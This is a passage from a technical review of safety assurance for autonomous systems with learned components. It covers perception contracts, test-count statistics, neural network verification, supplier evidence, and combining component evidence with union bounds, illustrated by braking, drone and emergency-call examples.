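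Liveness assumptions can go wrong even when they aren't circular. Narter and colleagues adapted their example from an earlier design that divides traffic conditions into urgent, warning and clear. The earlier design assumed that urgent conditions would always end eventually, and that warning conditions would too. Traffic that alternates forever between urgent and warning satisfies both assumptions but never lets the car move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that the road will always eventually be clear of both at the same time.

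### Promises that suit a learned component

For learned components such as the camera model, which have no checkable condition to assume, Zheng and colleagues suggest weaker promises. The component can give a set of possible values, guarantee accuracy with a stated probability, or promise different things in different scenarios. The researchers also stress that such a contract records only what developers intend, and that developers still have to show that the component does it.

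With a set-valued promise, the camera might report that the car ahead is between 18 and 24 metres away, and a cautious controller would act as if the distance were 18 metres. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to produce such sets for a small drone's vision system. Each set contains the true value with high probability. A control algorithm that used the sets landed the drone safely on a pad, while one that used the plain estimates failed.

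The answer "unknown" is the widest possible set, so a camera that always gives it is never wrong. The camera's contract must therefore limit how often it may answer "unknown" in ordinary conditions. The controller's contract must specify how the car responds, because if the car brakes hard at every "unknown", the driver behind may run into it.

A contract that gives an error probability should state whether it applies per reading or per drive. At ten readings a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 readings, so a camera that is right on 99.9% of readings is wrong about six times per drive. Those errors may be harmless if they are scattered, but six in a row could hide a car for more than half a second. The contract should therefore limit runs of errors as well as their average rate.

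Even a good promise can lose its meaning before it reaches the controller. Zheng and colleagues warn of losses wherever a system turns sensor data into symbols, symbols into decisions, or decisions into physical actions. Suppose that in fog the camera reports "unknown". The world model can store only objects with a position, so it leaves the entry out. The planner then finds an empty list and treats the road as clear. Each program may satisfy its own contract even though "unknown" has been turned into "clear". Engineers can look for such errors by passing known scenes through each conversion and checking that distances have the right unit and reference point, ranges have not narrowed, and "unknown" is still "unknown".

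### One perception contract in numbers

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a contract for learned perception in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and avoid hitting the car ahead. The contract assigns a set of permitted readings to each true state of the car, and it must meet two conditions. Conformance means the real perception system's readings always fall in the permitted set. Correctness means the controller keeps the car safe whichever permitted reading it receives. This separates the work well, because developers can test conformance on the camera and prove correctness for the controller.

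A moving car has access only to the reading, not to its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore trained a network to map a reading to the set of true states that could have produced it. They used about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from 20 weather conditions. The car then acted on the riskiest state in the set.

Miao and colleagues tried 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the learned perception networks alone, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the car crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish. In the remaining 12, conformance had failed: the true state was at some point outside the set. They had deliberately picked extreme weather, so the failure rate of 45 in 54 doesn't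 apply to ordinary driving.

On data the network had not trained on, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That rate is per reading, and a single drive consists of many readings, so the set can still miss the true state during a drive. The results also depended heavily on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with another, although the perception networks and the learned contract were identical. This may be because the controllers take the car through different states, some of which were rare in the training data. If so, a conformance rate measured with one controller may not hold for another, and the developer would have to list the controller among the camera's assumptions.

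### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, and one calculation worked only for the older rocket's horizontal speeds. Rushby cites the accident to argue that a component's interface must include assumptions about the physical system around it.

The braking contracts have similar gaps. The brakes have no listed assumption, so under the contract they slow the car equally well on ice. Vin and colleagues allow for the brakes' guarantee to fail in 1% of cases, and that allowance has to cover every slippery road. The equation d′ = d − (v − w) rules out a car that cuts in from the next lane, because the distance then drops all at once. But this assumption had to be stated, because Vin and colleagues had a computer check their proof, and a proof checker rejects any step that relies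 on something unstated. An assessor can therefore find the equation and question it.

Composing contracts can reveal an assumption missing from both parts' contracts. In Narter and colleagues' design, the road counts as clear when the obstacle is more than 15 metres away. The controller may then command any speed between a tenth and a fifth of the distance, so at 16 metres it may command 1.6 metres per second. But the vehicle accepts no command below 2 metres per second in its moving mode. When Narter and colleagues composed the two contracts, their software added the assumption that a clear road means a distance of at least 20 metres.

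The combined system works only if the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 metres away. A car that approaches an obstacle will usually pass through that range, so it makes sense to change a component. For example, the controller could always command at least 2 metres per second when it tells the car to move. The software can return stricter assumptions than necessary. It produced no unsound results in random trials, but only about 35% of the requirements it generated on nontrivial problems were exact. In the braking example, it found the weakest condition that works.

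A learned component has no formula from which to calculate its missing assumptions, so analysts search for them in data. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that refines a perception contract using both test data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The algorithm finds the conditions in which the flight is safe, and can also find conditions that may make it unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. An assumption about the sun's height is useful because an aircraft can check it by calculating the height from its position and the time.

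Both methods can only find assumptions about quantities that somebody included. The contracts of Narter and colleagues contain distances, speeds and traffic conditions but nothing about the road surface, so no calculation with them can reveal a problem with ice. A partial remedy is to treat the conditions of every test as assumptions until there is evidence that they don't matter. If the supplier measured the brakes on dry asphalt at 20 degrees with new tyres, all three conditions belong in the contract.

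## Gathering evidence for each part, built or bought

Some contracts are much easier to support with evidence than others. A short proof is enough for the filter in the braking system. The radar comes with its supplier's measurements. The camera model, which nobody guarantees, needs the most work.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence. Formal evidence is a mathematical proof about a model of the component. Statistical evidence is a calculated limit on a failure rate. Empirical evidence comes from controlled tests, including simulations and tests in which engineers deliberately break something. Operational evidence comes from real use.

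| Kind | What it supports | Where its validity ends | Example in the braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A property holds in every case the model covers | Where the real part differs from the model or its assumptions | The filter outputs the median of its inputs |
| Statistical | A failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | Where conditions of use differ from those the developer sampled | The camera's error rate in rain |
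| Empirical | The part behaved in a certain way in the tests | At the scenarios tested | Stopping distances on wet asphalt |
| Operational | The system behaved in a certain way in real use | At the conditions the cars met and the events someone reported | False braking in a pilot fleet |

The same tests can provide more than one kind of evidence. Three hundred braking runs on a track are empirical evidence about those runs. They are also statistical evidence about a wider set of conditions, but only if the developer picked the runs at random from that set. Engineers often pick difficult cases instead because these reveal faults faster. The share of failures among these cases is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road, so a developer usually needs both a random sample and a set of difficult cases, and has to report the two separately.

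Engineers also gather evidence in stages. Before a car exists, they can prove properties of the filter and the controller and run the camera model on recorded images. In simulation, the system's behaviour then affects its later inputs, so if the camera detects a car late, the next image shows that car closer. Connecting the real computer to the simulator reveals delays, and track tests reveal what the tyres and brakes do. Only a small pilot on public roads shows how the system copes with dirty lenses and the habits of real drivers. Results should pass both forward and back between stages, so that a failure on the track leads to new simulated scenarios.

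The simulator needs its own evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a simulation can look realistic without giving valid estimates of risk. A simulator with convincing rain and the wrong tyre friction might be good enough for testing the camera but would give wrong stopping distances.

### How many tests a claim needs

The earlier figures of 299 and 2,995 clean runs come from a general formula. A component that fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests, passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the required confidence, and solving for n gives the number of tests:

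n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a part's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) tests without a failure, which rounds up to 2,995. For a rate below 1 in a million, it takes about 3 million. At 95% confidence, the number of tests is close to 3 divided by the failure rate when that rate is small, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence has a smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99% increases the 2,995 tests to 4,603.

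These figures all assume that no test fails. If the plan allows for one failure, the developer needs about 4,740 tests to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. If the developer repairs the fault instead, they must repeat at least some of the tests because the component has changed.

For rare, severe failures, testing alone soon becomes impractical. If one run on a test track takes ten minutes, 3 million runs take 57 years without a break. Under aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years without a catastrophic failure.

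A simulator can complete 3 million runs, but they measure only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose one real situation in 10,000 contains something the simulator lacks, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the camera always fails in those situations. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed limit, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

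Pilot fleets have a different problem because they rarely meet emergencies. If 1,000 cars each meet one real emergency a year, they need three years to collect 2,995 of them. Evidence about false braking builds up much faster because a car could brake for no reason on any kilometre it drives. A pilot can therefore support a strong claim about false alarms but almost no claim about missed obstacles. Even a spotless record may result from cautious use or luck.

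Developers can reduce the number of tests they need by proving what is provable and testing only the rest, restricting the claim to easier conditions, or adding a second channel. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. The developer has to justify this assumption of independence when combining the evidence.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent, and images from the same video are not independent. A camera that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later, so ten thousand images from a hundred encounters are much closer to a hundred independent tests than to ten thousand.

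### One learned component, from requirements to integration

The best-documented way to build a safety case for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and the developer may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

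*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built in a driving simulator, and presents the complete safety case. SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and when a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check, which the developers added to prevent braking for objects that are not people.

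Borg and colleagues chose an easy operating domain for SMIRK: rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, and then the driver can do nothing.

**Requirements.** The developers set numerical limits for these hazards. Within 50 metres, the component may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres, it may produce false detections in at most 0.1%. To limit runs of errors, in 99% of sequences of five images it may miss a pedestrian at most once.

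Some of these thresholds are weakly justified. Borg and colleagues took a related one, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. Paterson and colleagues use a better method for a stop sign detector. They start with how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then account for how many signs are along the way and how many images the car gets of each. They conclude that the detector must detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. An assessor can question each step of this derivation, which isn't possible with a number taken from an example.

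**Data.** AMLAS requires the data to be relevant to the operating domain, complete, balanced and accurate. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developer has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones.

Borg and colleagues generated all their images in the simulator, from 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The developers trained the model on three of the human figures and tested it on two more. A separate company then verified the finished model on the remaining three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker). This is a much stricter test than holding back random images, which would have shown figures the model had already seen in training.

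A count of images can be misleading. The verification set has 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scenarios and show only three people.

**Training.** According to Delseny and colleagues, a trained model can fall short for three reasons: the chosen type of model may not be able to represent the right answer, the training data are only a sample, or training may stop before it finds the best version. More data help mainly with the sampling problem, so AMLAS also calls for developers to keep a log that justifies the type of model and the training method.

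SMIRK's detector is a standard network with about 7.5 million parameters. The developers set its confidence threshold so that false detections stayed within 0.1% on the development images. On their own test images, which contained new shapes, the rate rose to 0.42%. The detector alone failed the requirement, so the case depended on the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images.

On the verification set, the second network cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% of images to 0.015%. But it also rejected some real people as unfamiliar, so SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of images that showed one within 50 metres, up from 0.18%. Both new rates were within the limits, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements.

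Their own breakdown of the results gives reason for doubt. The second network raised the number of missed images from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman, but from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. Nearly all these extra misses were within 50 metres. If the construction worker appears in about a third of the close images, as the design of the data implies, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the close images that show him. That is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only on average across all three figures. The developers had trained the second network on three figures in ordinary clothes, so a construction worker may have looked too different.

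The limit on runs of errors is also inconsistent. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the reported results use a limit of 3%, under which the measured rate of 2.3% passes. Outsiders can find such discrepancies because Borg and colleagues published the whole case, which few manufacturers do.

Even an accurate count may measure the wrong thing. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the pedestrian's true outline closely enough. A box around half of a person counts as a false detection, although braking would be the right response.

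**Integration.** The last stage puts the component into the system. Borg and colleagues listed six features of an encounter, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, which gave 2,430 combinations. They then chose 25 scenarios that include every pair of values from different features at least once. Four of the 25 featured the construction worker. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both count as passes because the requirement was to start braking. If the scenarios had been a random sample, braking in all 25 would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of cases.

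Integration can also change the component itself. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely. The network in the car therefore differs slightly from the one the developer verified, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

SMIRK has run only in simulation, so Borg and colleagues consider the evidence about false alarms especially limited. The simulated cones and cubes poorly represent the advertising boards, statues and scarecrows found along a real country road.

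### What a proof about a neural network covers

Borg and colleagues relied on tests because testing is much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. A proof could in principle give stronger evidence, since it covers every input in a range.

Most tools take a range of inputs and calculate the range of outputs the network could produce. Suppose two neurons both receive a number x between −1 and 1, and each outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then subtracts one output from the other, so the result is always 0. A simple tool calculates that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and so gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. A better tool splits the problem into two cases. When x is negative, both outputs are 0, and when x is positive, both equal x, so the difference is 0 either way. But each split can double the number of cases, and a large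 network has many neurons to split on.

The number of tools in the annual neural network verification competition rose from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Both reports still call this kind of verification an open problem.

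The networks in both years ranged from those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A network's size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much. A proof for a large network may cover only tiny changes to one picture. Paterson and colleagues think the methods cannot scale to the networks in many industrial applications.

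The property typically proved for image networks is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount ε. A hundred such proofs cover a hundred pictures and the small variations of each. They may not cover the same scene with a pedestrian standing slightly further to the left, because moving a dark coat across a bright background changes some pixels by much more than ε.

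A proof is more useful when ε stands for something physical. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that adds a mathematical model of fog to the network and finds how dense the fog can become before the network's answer changes. An engineer can compare that density with the operating domain, though the result applies only to the pictures in the verification set and to fog that behaves like the model.

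Verification works better on networks with few inputs. If a learned controller receives only a distance and a speed, its input range is small enough that a tool may be able to cover all of it. CORA, one of the competing tools, can also analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. This is another reason to keep the braking system's camera model separate from its controller.

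Some of what is called verification is statistical evidence. In 2025 the tool NNV included a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its results, like those of a test, depend on how the user samples the inputs.

A network can also behave differently on a chip than in a proof, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the permitted inputs. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Since 2026 the inputs have had to be strictly within the limits, but a result very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

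An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check because it depends on the tool being free of bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. An assessor might reasonably ask for confirmation from a second, independently written tool.

### Parts from a supplier

A bought part comes with evidence that someone else gathered, and the integrator (the company that puts the parts together) has to work out how much of it still applies. The car and aircraft industries have rules for this.

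ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular car in mind. The supplier assumes what a typical car will need, derives requirements from those assumptions and gathers evidence that the part meets them. A radar maker might assume that the car will stop using the radar within 100 milliseconds of a fault signal. The integrator must then show that each assumption is true in the actual car. If the braking controller reads the fault signal only every 200 milliseconds, fixing the mismatch means changing either the car or the radar and redoing any evidence the change affects.

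Aviation has a comparable arrangement for reusable software components such as operating systems, described in the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148 (2004). Once the developer has taken a component through a real certification project, the FAA can issue a letter that later applicants may rely on. The developer must also tell those applicants about the component's interfaces, limitations and known faults, and which objectives of the aviation software standard it has met in full, in part or not at all. A later applicant must complete the unfinished objectives, which might include measuring the component's longest running time on the applicant's own processor. It must also show that it uses the component only within the stated limits.

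DO-297 (2005), an aviation guidance document, covers computers shared by several aircraft functions. It lets a manufacturer gain acceptance in steps, from a single hardware or software module to an application, the complete computer system, and finally its installation in the aircraft. Earlier acceptances reduce the later work, but the integrator must still show that all the applications together fit within the available memory and processor time, that the system can handle a module failure, and that the aircraft as a whole is safe. Rushby had AC 20-148 and DO-297 in mind when he called the mechanisms for approving aircraft components weak.

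Some suppliers can offer a proof that their code does what its specification requires. The seL4 microkernel, which can serve as a separation kernel, comes with a machine-checked proof of this kind. A car maker that uses seL4 must still show that its own hardware and configuration match the proof's assumptions. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, notes that the kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code and that such proofs are too expensive for most software.

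Enyedi proposes public collections of modules that human reviewers have certified, each with a contract and a record of its origin. The record matters because a test report is useless if the part delivered is not the part tested. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software updates, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them through the normal, digitally signed channel. The signature proved who had sent the updates but not that they were free of malicious code. An integrator therefore also needs evidence of how the supplier built the part, and must check that its own copy is identical to the certified one.

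The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give companies that build these models into products enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. At a minimum, the information must cover the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and where its training data came from. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

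Unlike a radar's data sheet, the Act's list contains no guarantee of accuracy. It also leaves out evaluation results, which suppliers of models with systemic risk have to document only for the authorities. The company that builds the product must therefore produce its own evidence that the product works for its purpose. If the product counts as high-risk, the Act makes that company responsible for the product's accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

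### Why a foundation model's scores are weak evidence for a product

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort emergency calls by urgency. The model's supplier reports an excellent score on medical exam questions and no problems in a safety evaluation.

The exam score is evidence about the model, but the company is selling a product that adds instructions, a speech recogniser, a database of addresses and a rule for handing calls to a human. If the speech recogniser turns "he can't breathe" into "he can breathe", the model's medical knowledge won't help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point, in the context of robots, that evidence about one object does not automatically transfer to another.

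The inputs also differ, because emergency calls are often spoken, incomplete and panicked, unlike exam questions. The benchmark is at best a random sample of exam questions, so a confidence limit calculated from it applies only to exam questions. Some of the questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory.

An average also treats all mistakes alike. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly might make its errors on minor ailments or on heart attacks. Most benchmarks count only whether the system completed the task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests separating safe from unsafe successes, and safe from unsafe failures. In an unsafe success, the system completes the task but breaks a safety rule. For example, an assistant that ranks a call correctly but reads the caller's medical history to the wrong person would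 score perfectly on an ordinary benchmark.

The clean safety evaluation has the same limits, and its sample size adds another. Suppose the supplier tried 500 dangerous requests and the model refused them all. By the formula above, the failure rate on such requests could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a product that receives 10,000 similar requests a day would comply with about 60 of them. This estimate assumes that users' requests resemble the ones in the evaluation, but people who want to misuse a product look for requests that work. The company may also have weakened the model's safeguards by retraining it, or given it tools that turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action.

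Better measurement software alone won't close this gap. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI models as part of a certification scheme. They observe that existing testing toolboxes were mostly developed separately from certification rules, so it is unclear how well their results prove compliance. Their scheme also accepts evidence that the developer followed a sound process and kept good records, which makes test results more credible but can't replace them. AMLAS doesn't provide a ready-made method either, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for conventional supervised learning and excluded large language models.

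A supplier's scores are still useful for choosing between models, and a poor score can be a good reason to reject one. To support a claim about the product, the company has to test the complete product on the kind of calls it receives. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one urgent call in 1,000, the company needs to test it on 2,995 urgent calls without a miss. If one call in twenty is urgent, that means collecting about 60,000 calls and having people with medical training judge how urgent each one was.

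## Combining the evidence when every part must work

The proof for the braking system holds only if perception, the controller and the brakes all satisfy their contracts in the same run. The evidence for each part is often a percentage, so the developer has to work out what those percentages guarantee together.

### The union bound

Suppose perception keeps its contract in a share p₁ of all runs, and the brakes keep theirs in a share p₂. Perception then fails in 1 − p₁ of the runs and the brakes fail in 1 − p₂. The share of runs in which at least one of them fails can't be larger than the sum of these two, because the sum counts every failing run at least once. Both contracts hold in all the other runs, so:

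P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

Mathematicians call this the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It is true no matter how the failures are related. With more contracts, the developer subtracts the sum of their failure shares from 1. Three contracts that each hold in 99% of runs all hold in at least 97% of runs, and ten such contracts all hold in at least 90%.

Assuming independent failures would raise these figures only slightly, to 97.03% and 90.44%. The bound is much too pessimistic only when failures tend to coincide. If all ten parts failed in the same runs, for example whenever the power supply dropped, all ten contracts would hold in 99% of runs.

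Percentages estimated from tests also have a confidence level. If three independent findings each have 99.9% confidence, the confidence that all three are correct is about 99.7% (0.999³). Findings from the same test runs aren't independent, but the union bound applies to confidence too and gives at least 99.7%.

These losses can make testing by parts expensive. A regulator who requires 99% success at 95% confidence would accept 299 clean runs of the whole car. If the developer tests ten parts separately instead, the tests must show that each part's failure rate is below 0.1%, at about 99.5% confidence. That takes roughly 5,300 clean tests per part, or 53,000 in total. This may still be worthwhile if a component test costs far less than a run of the whole car, but the bigger savings come from parts whose contracts are proven. Those contracts hold in every run, so they need no tests and don't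 lower the combined success rate or confidence.

### Proofs, tests and guarantees in one calculation

ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, automates this calculation. A user can support each contract with a proof, simulated runs or an assumption. If Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts the proof, the contract counts as holding in 100% of runs. The tool uses simulated runs to calculate a lower limit on the success rate, with a standard method that also works when some runs fail. For an assumption, the user enters a percentage and a confidence, perhaps from a supplier's data sheet. The tool then combines the contracts step by step and prints the evidence behind each result.

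The proof about perception needs clear air and a car ahead of normal width, so tests have to cover everything else. Vin and colleagues invented an operation, the weak merge, to join the two. The merged contract applies when either assumption holds and promises at least one of the two guarantees. If the proof covers a share s of the situations and the tested contract holds in a share p of the others, the merged contract holds in at least

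s + p(1 − s)

of all situations. A proof that covers half of them, combined with a 98% success rate in the rest, gives 99%.

The weak merge saves computing time because the weather and the width of the car ahead don't change during a run. The tool can draw a random scene and, if the starting state shows that the proof covers it, count it as a success without simulating it. This wouldn't work for a condition such as "the car ahead never brakes hard", which the tool can check only during the run.

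### Results for the braking system and a drone

For the braking system, Vin and colleagues proved the contracts of the median filter and the controller. They assumed the radar and laser guarantees, an exact speedometer, and brakes that meet their contract in 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. The proof about perception covered 35% of the scenes, so the tool simulated only the other 65%, for eight hours. For comparison, they also simulated all kinds of scenes for eight hours without using the sensor guarantees.

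Their second system is a drone that flies along a wall in simulated wind. It must stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is far from either. It finds its position by satellite and by tracking features on the ground with a camera. Vin and colleagues assumed that both methods are accurate to 0.3 metres, given good satellite reception and horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second. They also assumed a limit on how far wind pushes the drone off its commanded path. The conditions for all these guarantees held in 53% of scenes.

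| Analysis | Simulated runs | Runs counted without simulation | Failures | Guaranteed success rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, without sensor guarantees | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, tested as a whole | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, by parts | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

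The drone results are easier to interpret because neither analysis included a failure, so the limits follow from the formula for clean tests. The proof roughly doubled the number of clean runs, which halved the highest failure rate that the tests could not exclude, from 0.39% to 0.19%. After four hours, the analysis by parts had reached 99.64%, more than whole-system testing reached in eight. In general, a proof that covers half the situations lowers the failure-rate limit about as much as doubling the amount of testing.

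The gain looks larger for the braking system, where the analysis with sensor guarantees gave a better result after 15 minutes than the analysis without them gave after eight hours. But the comparison is less fair than it seems. Vin and colleagues describe the weaker result as a test of the car as a whole, but their published assurance case shows that it also combines figures for separate parts. The simulations gave 92.55% for perception, and combining this with the assumed 99% for the brakes by the union bound gave 91.55%. They also counted inaccurate distance readings as failures, rather than cars that came too close. A reading wrong by slightly more than 0.1 metres is often harmless, so a test that counted only dangerous approaches might have given a better figure than either analysis.

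The two braking analyses also give different estimates of how often perception is accurate across all scenes. The simulations without sensor guarantees put it at 93.9%, and the combination of proof and simulation put it at 96.4%. With samples this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken its guarantee. If so, perception was inaccurate in about 7% of the scenes that the tool counted as successes without simulating them, and 94.59% is too high. The published counts don't settle the cause, but assuming a guarantee is risky because the tool then doesn't simulate the scenes that could reveal an error in it. A spot check of 60 of these scenes would have had an almost 99% chance of catching a 7% failure rate.

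Vin and colleagues call both cases somewhat simplified and leave a larger industrial study for later. Their simulated camera's output is the true distance plus a little random noise, so the braking tests did not involve a learned model. The percentages apply only to the simulator. A result of 94.59% would not satisfy a regulator who demands 99%. Even perfect perception would only just meet that requirement, because the assumption about the brakes uses up the whole 1% allowance.

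The study's results are more encouraging about the time needed to write proofs. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the similarly complex drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to prove directly from the contract, and Lean checks every step, so if the AI makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof instead of accepting a false guarantee.

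### Test results depend on the rest of the system

The union bound works only if p₁ and p₂ are shares of the same runs. This condition is hard for test results to meet because, as the lane-keeping simulations suggested, a camera's failure rate can depend on the controller.

Suppose the camera fails in 0.5% of runs with long gaps between the cars and in 4% of runs with short gaps. With a cautious controller, one run in ten has short gaps, so the camera fails in 0.85% of all runs. A new controller follows more closely, and half of the runs have short gaps. The same camera now fails in 2.25% of runs, so its old success rate of 99.15% no longer holds.

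This limits the savings that Vin and colleagues expect from retesting only the changed component. A proof about an unchanged component still holds because it covers every possible run, but test results for that component apply only to the mix of runs that the tested system produced. The new controller therefore requires new evidence about the camera as well.

A change can still make a proof's assumption hold less often. The 35% in the braking study is unlikely to fall, because no controller can change the weather or the width of the car ahead. If the proof had assumed a gap of at least 20 metres, a controller that followed more closely would have made that assumption hold less often.

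Developers can limit the problem by reporting test results separately for each condition. If the camera's certificate lists one failure rate for long gaps and another for short ones, the developer can recalculate the average for the new controller. This works as long as the camera's failure rate for each kind of gap stays the same.

### Passing scores through a development pipeline

Developers of language-model products often have benchmark scores instead of contracts. In the 2026 conference paper *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, a way to combine such scores automatically. Each score goes into a record with six fields: the property, a plain-language description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset, so nobody can accidentally attach a score to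 a different version.

Software then updates the records with three operations. Propagation calculates a new record when the developer transforms something, such as when a dataset is used to train a model. If the dataset was recorded as containing no personal information, the framework replaces this yes-or-no statement with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data. Aggregation combines the records of parts that work side by side. Dependency makes one claim valid only if certain other claims are valid.

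Zhao illustrates the operations with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its developer has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95 and adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. Propagation takes the weighted average of the two scores, 0.92. That is the right figure for a document picked at random, but users' questions don't sample the documents that way. If half of their questions concern the new material, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers is 0.875.

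A bigger gap in the dependency rule is that it leaves out the model that writes the answers. Under the rule, the chatbot counts as truthful if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones, but the model can still misread a correct document or make something up.

In the last stage of the example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises after release from 2% to 5%, above the limit of 4%, so the software automatically reinstalls the previous version. Zhao suggests that users had started asking about topics the documents cover poorly. If so, the previous version is unlikely to help, because it probably has no better documents on those topics.

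For aggregation, Zhao gives the example of two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A conservative rule, according to the paper, might be to give the combination the lower score. But this rule isn't conservative. Suppose three models answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides:

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
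| 5–6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7–8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9–10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each model is right on six questions out of ten, but the majority is right on only four. The rule would have promised 60%.

If three models are each wrong on a share f of the questions, the correct bound is that their majority vote is wrong on at most 1.5f. The models cast an average of 3f wrong votes per question, and a wrong majority takes at least two. For models that are each wrong on 1% of questions, the limit is 1.5%. The same limit applies to the median filter in the braking system, because the median can be wrong only if at least two of the three sensors are. If the three models in the earlier example made independent errors, their majority vote would be right on about 65% of questions, better than any one of them.

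Zhao allows users to choose other rules, and the records are useful whichever they choose. But unlike Vin and colleagues, Zhao does not prove that the paper's rules are sound, so software that applies them automatically could quickly produce wrong scores.

### Combining evidence by argument

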